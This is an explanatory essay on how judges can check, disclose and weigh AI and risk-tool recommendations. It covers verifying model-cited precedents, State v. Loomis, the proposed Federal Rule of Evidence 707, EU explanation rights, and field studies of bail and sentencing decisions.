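The war crimes experiment tested how a model used precedent in a prepared case. A model drafting a real judgment may have to find the precedents itself, and it can cite a case that doesn't exist, a real case that a higher court has overruled, or a valid case about something else. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, the Malaysian Bar told lawyers in July 2025 not to use generative AI to cite or verify case law, and to check all its output against authoritative sources. Judges would be wise to follow both instructions.

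Citations need to be checked even when a system's error rate is low. Suppose 5% of a system's citations are wrong and the errors are independent. A draft with 20 citations then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

The following civil case is invented, as are its precedents. A driver knocked Ms B off her bicycle and broke her leg, and doctors expect a full recovery within nine months. A language model proposes an award of $60,000 for her pain and suffering and cites three cases. The judge or a clerk can check them in this order:

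1. Look up each case in an official database or law report, by its citation and by the parties' names.
2. Read the cited passage, and make sure it is the court's ruling and not a lawyer's argument or a dissent.
3. Check whether a later decision or statute has changed the law, and whether the decision binds this court.
4. Compare the facts that determined the outcome.
5. Search for cases that point the other way.

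| Case the model cited | What the check finds | Support for $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *Arden v. Pike* | No such case exists | None |
| *Colby v. Marsh* | A higher court has overruled it | None |
| *Denton v. Vale* | The injury was permanent | Little or none |

The citation for *Arden* leads to a page in the middle of a shipping case, and a search for the party names finds nothing. Since databases can be incomplete, the clerk also asks the registry of the court that supposedly decided the case. The registry has no record of it. Asking the model whether *Arden* is real would not be a proper check, because it could generate a false confirmation as easily as it generated the false case. The judge should remove the citation and anything in the draft that depends on it.

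*Colby* is real, and the court awarded $55,000 for a broken leg that healed. Three years later, a higher court overruled it because the sum for pain included lost earnings, which the claimant had also recovered separately. The judge needs to read the later decision, because a court can overrule one part of a case and leave the rest intact. Here the higher court rejected the amount, which is what the model cited *Colby* for.

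*Denton* is still good law, and the award was $60,000, but the court's main reason for that amount was that the claimant would never walk again without a stick. The claimant was also a pedestrian, while Ms B was a cyclist, but the court's reasons did not depend on that. A judge who sets a precedent aside because of a difference should be able to say why the difference matters. Xu found Chinese courts dismissing Guiding Cases in a single sentence saying the facts were different, which gives the losing party no way to tell whether the difference was important.

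Checking the three citations shows that the proposal lacks support, but it doesn't show what Ms B should get. The judge must also look for cases the model did not cite, searching by the legal issue and the decisive fact as well as the words of the draft. Good places to look include the driver's submissions, the decision that overruled *Colby*, and later cases that cite it. The judge could also ask the model for an argument for a lower award, with authorities, as long as somebody checks each one.

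Suppose this search finds two appeal decisions that awarded $18,000 and $20,000 for broken legs that healed completely. Adjusted for inflation, those awards are worth $21,000 and $24,000 today. In one of them, the court also said that awards for permanent injuries are no guide to temporary ones, so if that decision binds the judge, *Denton* cannot support the $60,000. The judge could still award Ms B more than $24,000 if she had suffered unusual pain or complications, but would need medical evidence of them.

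## Could the parties see the recommendation and contest it?

A clerk might need an hour to find out that a higher court had overruled *Colby v. Marsh*. The driver's lawyer may already know and has a strong reason to mention it, since the driver or an insurer would have to pay the $60,000. Showing the parties a recommendation is fair to them, and it is also one of the easiest ways for a judge to find errors in it.

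Mr A knows whether one of the convictions on his score sheet belongs to his cousin, and his lawyer has the letter from the drug clinic. The prosecutor may know that Mr A lost his job last week. Each side tends to point out only the errors that hurt it, so the judge needs to hear from both.

How much the parties can correct depends on what they receive. If Mr A receives only the score, he can say little more than that it seems too high. If he also receives the completed form, he can correct a wrong answer. He needs the weights to show that the answer changed the result, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do. Mr A needs the validation study, and probably an expert, to challenge the percentages.

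### Three ways a recommendation reaches the judge

A party may offer a recommendation as evidence, for example when a prosecutor calls an expert to testify about a defendant's score. The other side can object, cross-examine the expert and call its own, but only if it learns of the recommendation early enough to prepare. It also needs to know how the first party obtained the output. A committee in Ontario has proposed civil rules that would require disclosure of the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

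More often, a probation or pretrial officer includes the recommendation in an official report. There may then be no witness to cross-examine, so the parties depend on seeing the report. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had based a death sentence partly on information in a presentence report that the lawyers had not seen. The US Supreme Court overturned the sentence. The leading opinion's reason was that Gardner had had no opportunity to "deny or explain" the information. In *State v. Skaff* (1989), a Wisconsin appeal court applied the same reasoning to lesser penalties. The court thought nobody was better placed than the defendant to correct or complete such a report.

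A recommendation is hardest to contest when the judge obtains it privately, perhaps by pasting Mr A's file into a language model and asking for a suitable sentence. Unless the judge tells the parties, they have no reason to suspect there is anything to contest. The American Bar Association's model code of conduct bars judges from investigating the facts of a case independently. It allows them to get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert, but only if they tell the parties beforehand whom they will consult and about what, and give the parties a chance to respond to the advice. The drafters had human experts in mind, but parties have just as much need to respond when the advice comes from a machine.

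A workable test for disclosing an AI output is whether it gave the judge something the parties have not had a chance to address, such as a new fact, a risk estimate, a comparable case or a proposed sentence. If the model suggests 18 months because of Mr A's "long-standing addiction", the parties have not had a chance to address either the figure or the addiction. Judges don't normally disclose their clerks' memos or their own legal research, and it would be excessive to announce every use of a grammar checker.

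| How the judge got it | What the parties should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| A party offered it as evidence | The output, the inputs, the name and version of the system, and the evidence that it works | Early enough to find an expert |
| It came in an official report | The whole report, the completed score sheet and the scoring instructions | Several days before the hearing |
| The judge obtained it privately | The instruction, a list of the documents supplied, and the unedited output | Before the judge decides, with time to respond |

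The timing in the last row matters. The English tax judge who used Copilot for summaries disclosed it in the published decision, which seems adequate for a summary the judge had not used to evaluate the case. Disclosing a proposed sentence only in the decision would let Mr A appeal, but too late to prevent the mistake. The Chinese judges who put their search results in an internal part of the file create a similar problem, because the losing party cannot explain why a case the judge found differs from theirs.

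### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on contesting a risk score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

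The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The Department of Corrections had warned in the report against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in prison and the rest under supervision.

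Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge refused, saying that the scores had only supported his view and that he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures, in three ways.

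Loomis's first objection concerned secrecy. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but Northpointe treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. Loomis compared his position with Gardner's. The court called the comparison "imperfect" because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. The assessment listed 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and Loomis could check those answers. But like Rodríguez, he could not have shown that correcting an answer should lower his score.

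Loomis's second argument was that a score based on group data violated his right to an individualized sentence. The court agreed this would be a problem if the score decided the outcome. It cited the Department of Corrections' example of a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, who will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never been violent. But the court thought a score considered alongside other factors gives the judge more information about the individual. The department expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

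Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. Because the method was secret, neither side could say with confidence how it did so. Loomis believed that it treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with others of the same gender. The court still accepted the use of gender, holding that it made the tool more accurate and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender. The court did not decide whether this use denied him equal protection, because he had not argued that it did.

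No justice dissented. The court upheld the sentence and set limits on how judges may use COMPAS:

| A judge may use the score to help | A judge may not use the score |
|---|---|
| Divert low-risk offenders from prison | To determine whether someone goes to prison |
| Assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community | As the determinative factor in that assessment |
| Set conditions of probation and supervision, and respond to violations | To determine how severe the sentence is |

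The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together. If a high score helps persuade a judge that Mr A can't live safely in the community, the judge will probably send him to prison, and the score will have influenced that decision even though it must not determine it.

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to list the limits and give five warnings:

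- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
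- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The main objection to these warnings is that a judge has no way to weigh them. Suppose a judge reads the third warning next to a score of 8 out of 10 for a black defendant. The judge can't tell from the warning whether to treat the score as a 7 or a 4, or to ignore it, and the secrecy described in the first warning makes this harder to work out.

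Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over her dissent. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, though a trial judge is unlikely to be able to do this if the state's highest court could not find out how the tool worked.

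Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but a defendant can almost never enforce it. Loomis's judge had named the score as a reason for refusing probation, and the judge's later statement that it made no difference helped to defeat the appeal. The warnings are probably most useful as a reason to give a secret score little weight from the start.

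### The reliability test for expert evidence

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test for scientific evidence. The court did not consider this argument because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

At a federal trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert's opinion to show that the opinion more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury decide the case, and the opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether it is generally accepted in the field. The Court later extended the judge's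 duty to check reliability to expert testimony that isn't scientific.

This test would raise difficult questions about Mr A's tool, whose sample is old and comes from another region, and about the conviction that might be his cousin's. An expert who is cross-examined may also have to disclose the facts and data behind an opinion, which would be a problem for a company that keeps its formula secret.

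Courts never ask these questions about most risk scores, because judges use the scores at stages where the rules on admitting evidence are relaxed or absent. Slobogin notes that federal law exempts pretrial detention hearings from those rules, and that courts apply them loosely when they commit people to hospital. Practice varies by place and type of crime. A common justification for relaxing the rules is that judges, unlike jurors, can allow for flaws in the evidence. Courts also usually demand less certainty at these hearings than at a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

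Slobogin thinks neither consideration justifies taking away someone's liberty on irrelevant or unreliable evidence. His argument seems strongest when the tool is secret. An experienced judge may well give less weight to a witness who keeps changing his story, but cannot correct for a flaw in a formula that nobody in the courtroom has seen.

Contesting the recommendation may be impractical at a bail hearing, which may last only minutes. If a court system uses one tool on 5,000 defendants a year and a proper challenge takes two days, challenging it every time would take 10,000 court days a year. In practice, most defendants would never bring a challenge, and those who did might get different answers about the same tool from different judges.

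This is a good reason to adopt Slobogin's proposal, described earlier, for an independent body to vet each tool once for the whole jurisdiction. The body could spend months examining each tool, with access to the formula and the records, and publish its findings. Defence lawyers should be able to take part, because a mistake would affect all 5,000 people. The approval should expire after a few years. Where no such body exists, Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint an expert, and a state judge may have a similar power.

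### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers the opinions of expert witnesses, so a party might avoid it by offering a program's output through someone who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. In May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed a new Rule 707 to prevent this (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if the same opinion from a human witness would have had to meet them. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

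The committee published the draft for comment that August and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Only 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad because it might cover emails and faxes. Others wanted the rule to require notice to the other side. Another objection, made in testimony for a January hearing, was that no rule was needed yet because parties were unlikely to try to offer such evidence without an expert (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

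The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Critics feared that parties would see a rule setting conditions for evidence without an expert as an invitation to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems right about the law, but lawyers might still leave the expert out more often if a rule explained how.

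On 7 May 2026, the committee favoured a revised version that dealt with several of these objections. It covers only "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires reasonable notice, so that the other side has "a fair opportunity to meet" the evidence. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

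In a draft note to the rule, the committee suggests asking whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the other side has received as much information as a human expert would have to disclose. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable, unless studies establish a low error rate. A sentence proposed by a language model would probably fail this test, because no study can give an error rate for legal correctness.

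The committee members disagreed about whether courts need Rule 707. The Justice Department's representative said the problem had not yet appeared in court and she would rather not have the rule. A federal public defender answered that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence. She thought a plain copy of a phone's contents might not need an expert, but a court should test an AI tool's conclusions about who on the phone was connected to whom.

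The committee decided not to publish the new version yet but to discuss it with technical experts and lawyers in the autumn. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for the June meeting and asked for no action on the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was at least three years from taking effect.

At the autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, speakers struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Before the meeting, LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* had also raised the question of whether a party can properly test admitted evidence if there is no expert to cross-examine at trial. In early November, when Rule 707 was still only a draft, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI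 Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

Even if the courts adopt it, the rule won't help defendants like Mr A, because it concerns evidence at trial and the Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply at sentencing or bail hearings. A sentencing judge can still use the questions in the draft note.

### European rights to an explanation

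The European Union gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions, whether or not anyone offers the output as evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

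The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. By that standard, it could be enough to tell Mr A that at 25 he would score 4 and the tool would not recommend custody.

The ruling also requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the justices ruled without seeing the formula. A judge who can inspect the formula with an expert's help may be able to protect the company's business and still find out whether a wrong answer changed the score.

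The ruling would not apply directly to Mr A's sentencing even if he lived in Vienna. The work of criminal justice authorities falls under a separate 2016 directive instead of the GDPR, and that directive's right of access does not mention the logic involved. The GDPR does apply to civil courts, with possible exceptions for judicial proceedings. But its right to information about the logic is aimed at automated decisions, and a judge's decision may not count as automated if the judge only considers a recommendation.

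Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies in criminal courts. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the role an AI system played in it. The right covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and some that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. EU or national law can make exceptions.

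The right to an explanation may not cover Mr A's tool, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only apply rules written by people. He could therefore be entitled to an explanation if a language model drafted his sentence, but not if a points table recommended custody. He would have a stronger claim if the developers used machine learning to derive the points from data.

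Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 depends on a system being classed as high-risk, defendants probably can't make much use of it before then.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights generally gives the parties a right to see and comment on all the evidence and submissions meant to influence the court, regardless of what counts as AI. This right clearly covers a risk score in a probation report. Whether it covers a draft the judge privately requested from an AI system is less clear, because courts have traditionally kept internal working papers confidential. The judge can avoid the problem by giving both sides the draft and a few days to respond.

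## Do judges decide better with a recommendation, and when should they depart from it?

Even if both sides have checked the recommendation in Mr A's case and found no mistakes, the judge still needs to know whether following it is likely to produce a better decision than ignoring it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi split this into three questions: whether the tool predicts the event, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

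A tool may predict better than chance but worse than an experienced judge. Even a tool that predicts better than judges may not improve their decisions, because they can ignore its recommendations or depart from them in the wrong cases.

When a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no, overriding a tool's yes-or-no recommendations helps only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases where the judge overrides it. If a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases and wrong in 8 of the 20 that a judge overrides, the judge corrects 8 mistakes and makes 12 new ones, which leaves 66 correct decisions. If the tool was wrong in 14 of those 20, the judge ends up with 78. A judge who chose the 20 cases at random would, on average, correct only 6 mistakes and end up with 62 correct decisions.

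### Tools against judges

A tool's predictions are hard to compare with a judge's because judges make decisions, which may not reflect their predictions. A judge may imprison someone who is unlikely to reoffend if the crime deserves it. The comparison is also hard because nobody can see what a jailed person would have done if released, which is the selective-labels problem described earlier.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) reduced the first difficulty by studying bail decisions in which judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest. To address the second, they used the fact that courts had assigned cases to judges at random and some judges released more people than others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study in detail.

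An invented example shows how random assignment helps. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 85 of 100 similar defendants, and 20 miss court. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 6 of the 15 extra people released miss court, or 40%. That is an estimate for defendants whom only the strict judge would jail. It doesn't cover the 15 defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. For defendants like these, Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations under several assumptions about how much the judges might have known that wasn't in the data.

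They then simulated letting a machine-learning algorithm choose whom to release. The algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The judges' mistakes followed a pattern. They released defendants with a 75% risk nearly as often as defendants with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, not only the riskiest. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, perhaps because it applied their usual approach more consistently.

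These are simulated gains from an algorithm built for research, and most courts use much simpler tools. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing those judges' decisions with an algorithm's in the cases where they went wrong improved outcomes, but the effect of replacing every decision depended on how one weighed the harm of jail against the harm of misconduct.

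The Public Safety Assessment compares less well with judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied its use in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there choose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a promise to return to court that requires no payment. The local version of the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%. If judges had always followed the tool, they would have produced more false positives than their own decisions did. False positives here are people who had to post cash bail but would have caused no trouble on a signature bond.

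*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the researchers could estimate this difference only as a range, because selective labels are a problem here too. When the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, the data don't show what the person would have done on a signature bond. The researchers therefore had to allow for anything from none of these people causing trouble to all of them doing so. Even at the end of the range most favourable to the tool, it produced more false positives.

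Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that for missed hearings, the judges' own decisions were preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly granted signature bond. For new violent crime, the minimum ratio was 0.35. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and could not conclude at any of them that the tool alone was better.

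In San Francisco, the same tool was far more lenient than the judges. *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Slobogin, 2023) cites a study of 2,298 people arrested there. The tool recommended detention for 17% of black, 24% of white and 9% of Hispanic arrestees, while judges detained 65%, 58% and 52% respectively. Whether a tool is harsh or lenient depends on the local judges it is compared with and on the local matrix that converts its scores into recommendations. A judge should therefore ask how the tool's recommendations compare with decisions in the same court.

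### What changed when judges saw the score

The Dane County data come from what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first field experiment to test how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting record only if the last digit was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or time in the area.

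The percentages below come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report for 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

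In these counts, judges who had not seen the recommendations agreed with them 70% of the time, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give that figure for judges who had seen them. Seeing the score raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that judges rely on a tool.

Because access to the score was randomized, the researchers could compare error rates without knowing how everyone on cash bail would have behaved otherwise. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. If judges without the score release 55 of those 70 and judges with it release 52, the score has led judges to impose cash bail unnecessarily on 3 more defendants. To calculate this difference, the researchers need to know only that the total, here 70, is about the same in both groups.

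They found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new offence or a new violent offence. This held for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants. Imai and colleagues used a different method on essentially the same data and saw hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards higher-risk men.

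This is the best evidence available on the third question, but it covers one county and only about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. Judges saw the score in half their cases and might have learned how it worked and applied that knowledge to the other half, which would hide some of its effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which showing the score would help, and it seemed worthwhile only when the scores for missed hearings and new offences were both relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Showing the score in just those cases would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point overall.

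Weaker studies are a little more encouraging. A 2019 review of 22 observational studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that using the tools was associated with lower odds of being locked up (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85), but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### How judges depart from recommendations

In Virginia, a sentencing tool identifies people convicted of drug and property offences whose risk is low enough for an alternative to prison or jail. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) found that in 2016 only 42% of the people it rated low-risk received an alternative sentence. Use of the tool varied widely between judges and between circuits, and one judge likened using it to going to psychics.

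Contempt for the tool was only one reason. A strong majority of the judges surveyed agreed that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. A judge who jails a low-risk man because no treatment programme has a place for him may still accept the prediction.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the same tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that a defendant's age, marital status and employment each predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool advised. Race predicted harsher departures, with longer sentences for black defendants. The tool's influence weakened over time. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation to avoid prison would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This estimate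 is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score.

More reoffending after a judge overrides a recommendation would not by itself prove that the override was wrong, since the judge may have been lenient because a young defendant was less to blame. A harsher sentence based on race has no such justification.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that some of the 62 judges in their sample made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones. The researchers collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people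 with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. The evidence is only suggestive because the sample has so few judges, but it fits the arithmetic above, since both groups used additional information and only one group's information helped identify the tool's mistakes.

An earlier version of that study, cited in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), found that judges were more likely to be harsher than the score-based recommendation after a prominent event. One example is when someone else whom a local court had released is arrested for a violent crime, which gives the judge no information about the next defendant.

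### Two ways a recommendation can mislead

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to be pulled towards the first number they see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments that found it in professional judges. If a tool proposes 18 months for Mr A, a judge who would otherwise have chosen 8 might settle on 12 and feel entirely independent because they rejected the proposal. Counting how often judges override the tool would not reveal this effect.

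Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and neglect other evidence. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which people judged legal cases either before or after seeing an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, the judgments of people who had judged first were closer to what the testimonies indicated. When it was right, seeing it before judging seemed to help in the first experiment, but there was no significant benefit in the larger second experiment.

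A judge can follow the better procedure by reading the file and writing down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before opening the recommendation. If the two differ, the judge can then look for the reason. This takes a few minutes, so it may not suit a bail hearing that lasts less than five.

The studies of actual court decisions give clearer evidence of judges ignoring tools than of judges deferring to them. The Virginia judges usually withheld the alternative sentence, and in about a quarter of cases the Dane County judges went against a recommendation they had seen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest excessive reliance. But in a 2019 national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendation. Both findings can be true, because judges would often have made the same decision without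 the recommendation.

Averages may also hide particular cases in which judges defer to a score. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores selectively. One judge usually looked into the reasons for a high score, but found scores most useful when he had rushed into court without time to read the file. Others set aside scores that seemed too high for a defendant with an old record or too low for a case involving a serious weapon. Several worried about newspaper coverage if they released someone who then hurt somebody, and one admitted citing the score to justify a release that a victim opposed. In open court, judges mentioned scores that supported their decisions and introduced contrary scores with "despite". Using a score this way gives a judge political cover but doesn't improve the decision.

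With language models, a better decision is harder to define, because a proposed criminal sentence has no error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues asked Llama 3, an open model, to make the Dane County bail decisions, and it also produced more false positives than the judges. But it saw only the facts used by the Public Safety Assessment, while the judges had the police account and could hear the lawyers. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a newer model with the whole file would perform, and it does not show how a judge would decide with such a model's help.

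*AI-Curiosity on the Bench* mentions experiments that compared lawyers' work with and without a chatbot. Its own focus groups recorded judges' views on AI but did not measure their decisions. Some of the senior judges said that an assistant may prepare a chronology or an analysis of the cases, but that they go back to the documents and the cases when writing the judgment. The same habit would help with a machine-written draft. An experiment could give judges a model's draft in randomly chosen cases, preferably with some planted errors, and count how many errors reached the judgment.

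### Should judges have to follow a good tool?

Slobogin thinks that before trial, the result of a well-validated tool should normally decide the outcome. A court would detain someone only if the tool rated him high-risk, and a judge could depart from the result only on extremely persuasive evidence. His examples are a man who has threatened to kill his wife if released, and a man who missed two earlier hearings when he had no job or car but now has both.

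He says developers should train the tool on local data, researchers should re-evaluate it periodically, and it should both rank people well and give accurate percentages. He argues that a tool that met these conditions would probably predict better than most judges, and that few people would be detained. In a study of Cook County, Illinois, the Public Safety Assessment rated only 7% of defendants high-risk for missing court and 8% for violence.

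His main argument for making the result presumptive is that judges otherwise return to their old habits. When Kentucky introduced a pretrial tool that state rules let judges disregard, releases rose sharply and then fell back. He adds that the Public Safety Assessment's factors are open to inspection, while judges rarely write down their reasons at bail hearings. Asking judges to consider a defendant's whole story may not help the defendant, because a judge can treat a deprived childhood as a sign of danger instead of a reason for leniency.

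The Dane County results weigh against this proposal. Judges there required cash bail less often than the tool recommended, and less often when it was unnecessary, so making them follow the tool would probably have hurt defendants. Slobogin himself cites a New Mexico study that found a "false positive rate" of 71% even if courts detained only people with the top score. This apparently means that 71% of the people detained would have stayed out of trouble. A strong presumption would prevent good overrides along with bad ones, and Angelova and colleagues found that some judges make good ones. Slobogin's conditions would also be hard to meet, because few validation studies report whether a tool's percentages are accurate.

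The evidence is stronger for the proposal's presumption that people with low scores go free than for its presumption that people with high scores stay in jail. The first would restrain judges who detain people too readily, as those in San Francisco may have done. Under the second, people the tool wrongly rated high-risk would be detained unless the judge had unusually strong evidence for releasing them.

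The argument also depends on the pretrial setting, where the judge mainly has to assess risk. At sentencing, the judge must also consider blame, and under rulings such as *Loomis* and *Malenchik* a score cannot determine the sentence. Mr A's judge should therefore treat the custody recommendation as one piece of evidence about risk, with no presumption in its favour.

### When an override is sound

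A judge has good reason to depart from a forecast after learning something relevant that the system did not count. "Incremental validity" is researchers' term for how much a fact improves prediction beyond what is already in the score. A fact can predict reoffending well and still have no incremental validity if the score already includes it.

Mr A's job is a fact of this kind, because the tool has already taken points off for his work and his treatment. The invented 40% arrest rate for people with his score therefore reflects both, and a judge who lowers it to 30% because he now has a job has counted the job twice. Slobogin's man with the new job and car is different, because the Public Safety Assessment does not use employment as an input. The same fact can justify overriding one tool but not another, so the judge needs the list of inputs.

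Suppose Mr A has a mentor, a retired builder who has met him every week for six months. The tool has no question about mentors. Ideally, the judge would have a study of people who match Mr A on everything the tool counts. Suppose researchers followed 200 people who shared his three static facts and were all in work and in treatment. Police arrested 12 of the 60 who had a mentor (20%) and 49 of the 140 who did not (35%). Work and treatment cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study had both, so having a mentor adds something to the forecast.

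No court is likely to have that study, so the judge will have to question the mentor. Has he met Mr A every week, and can anyone confirm it? Will he continue after the sentence? What has he done when things went wrong? If he has mainly driven Mr A to the drug clinic, the treatment item already reflects some of that help. If he also persuaded Mr A to stop seeing the friends he used to steal with, that is new information. The judge cannot turn the answers into a percentage but can reasonably conclude that Mr A's risk is somewhat lower than the tool's figure for his group.

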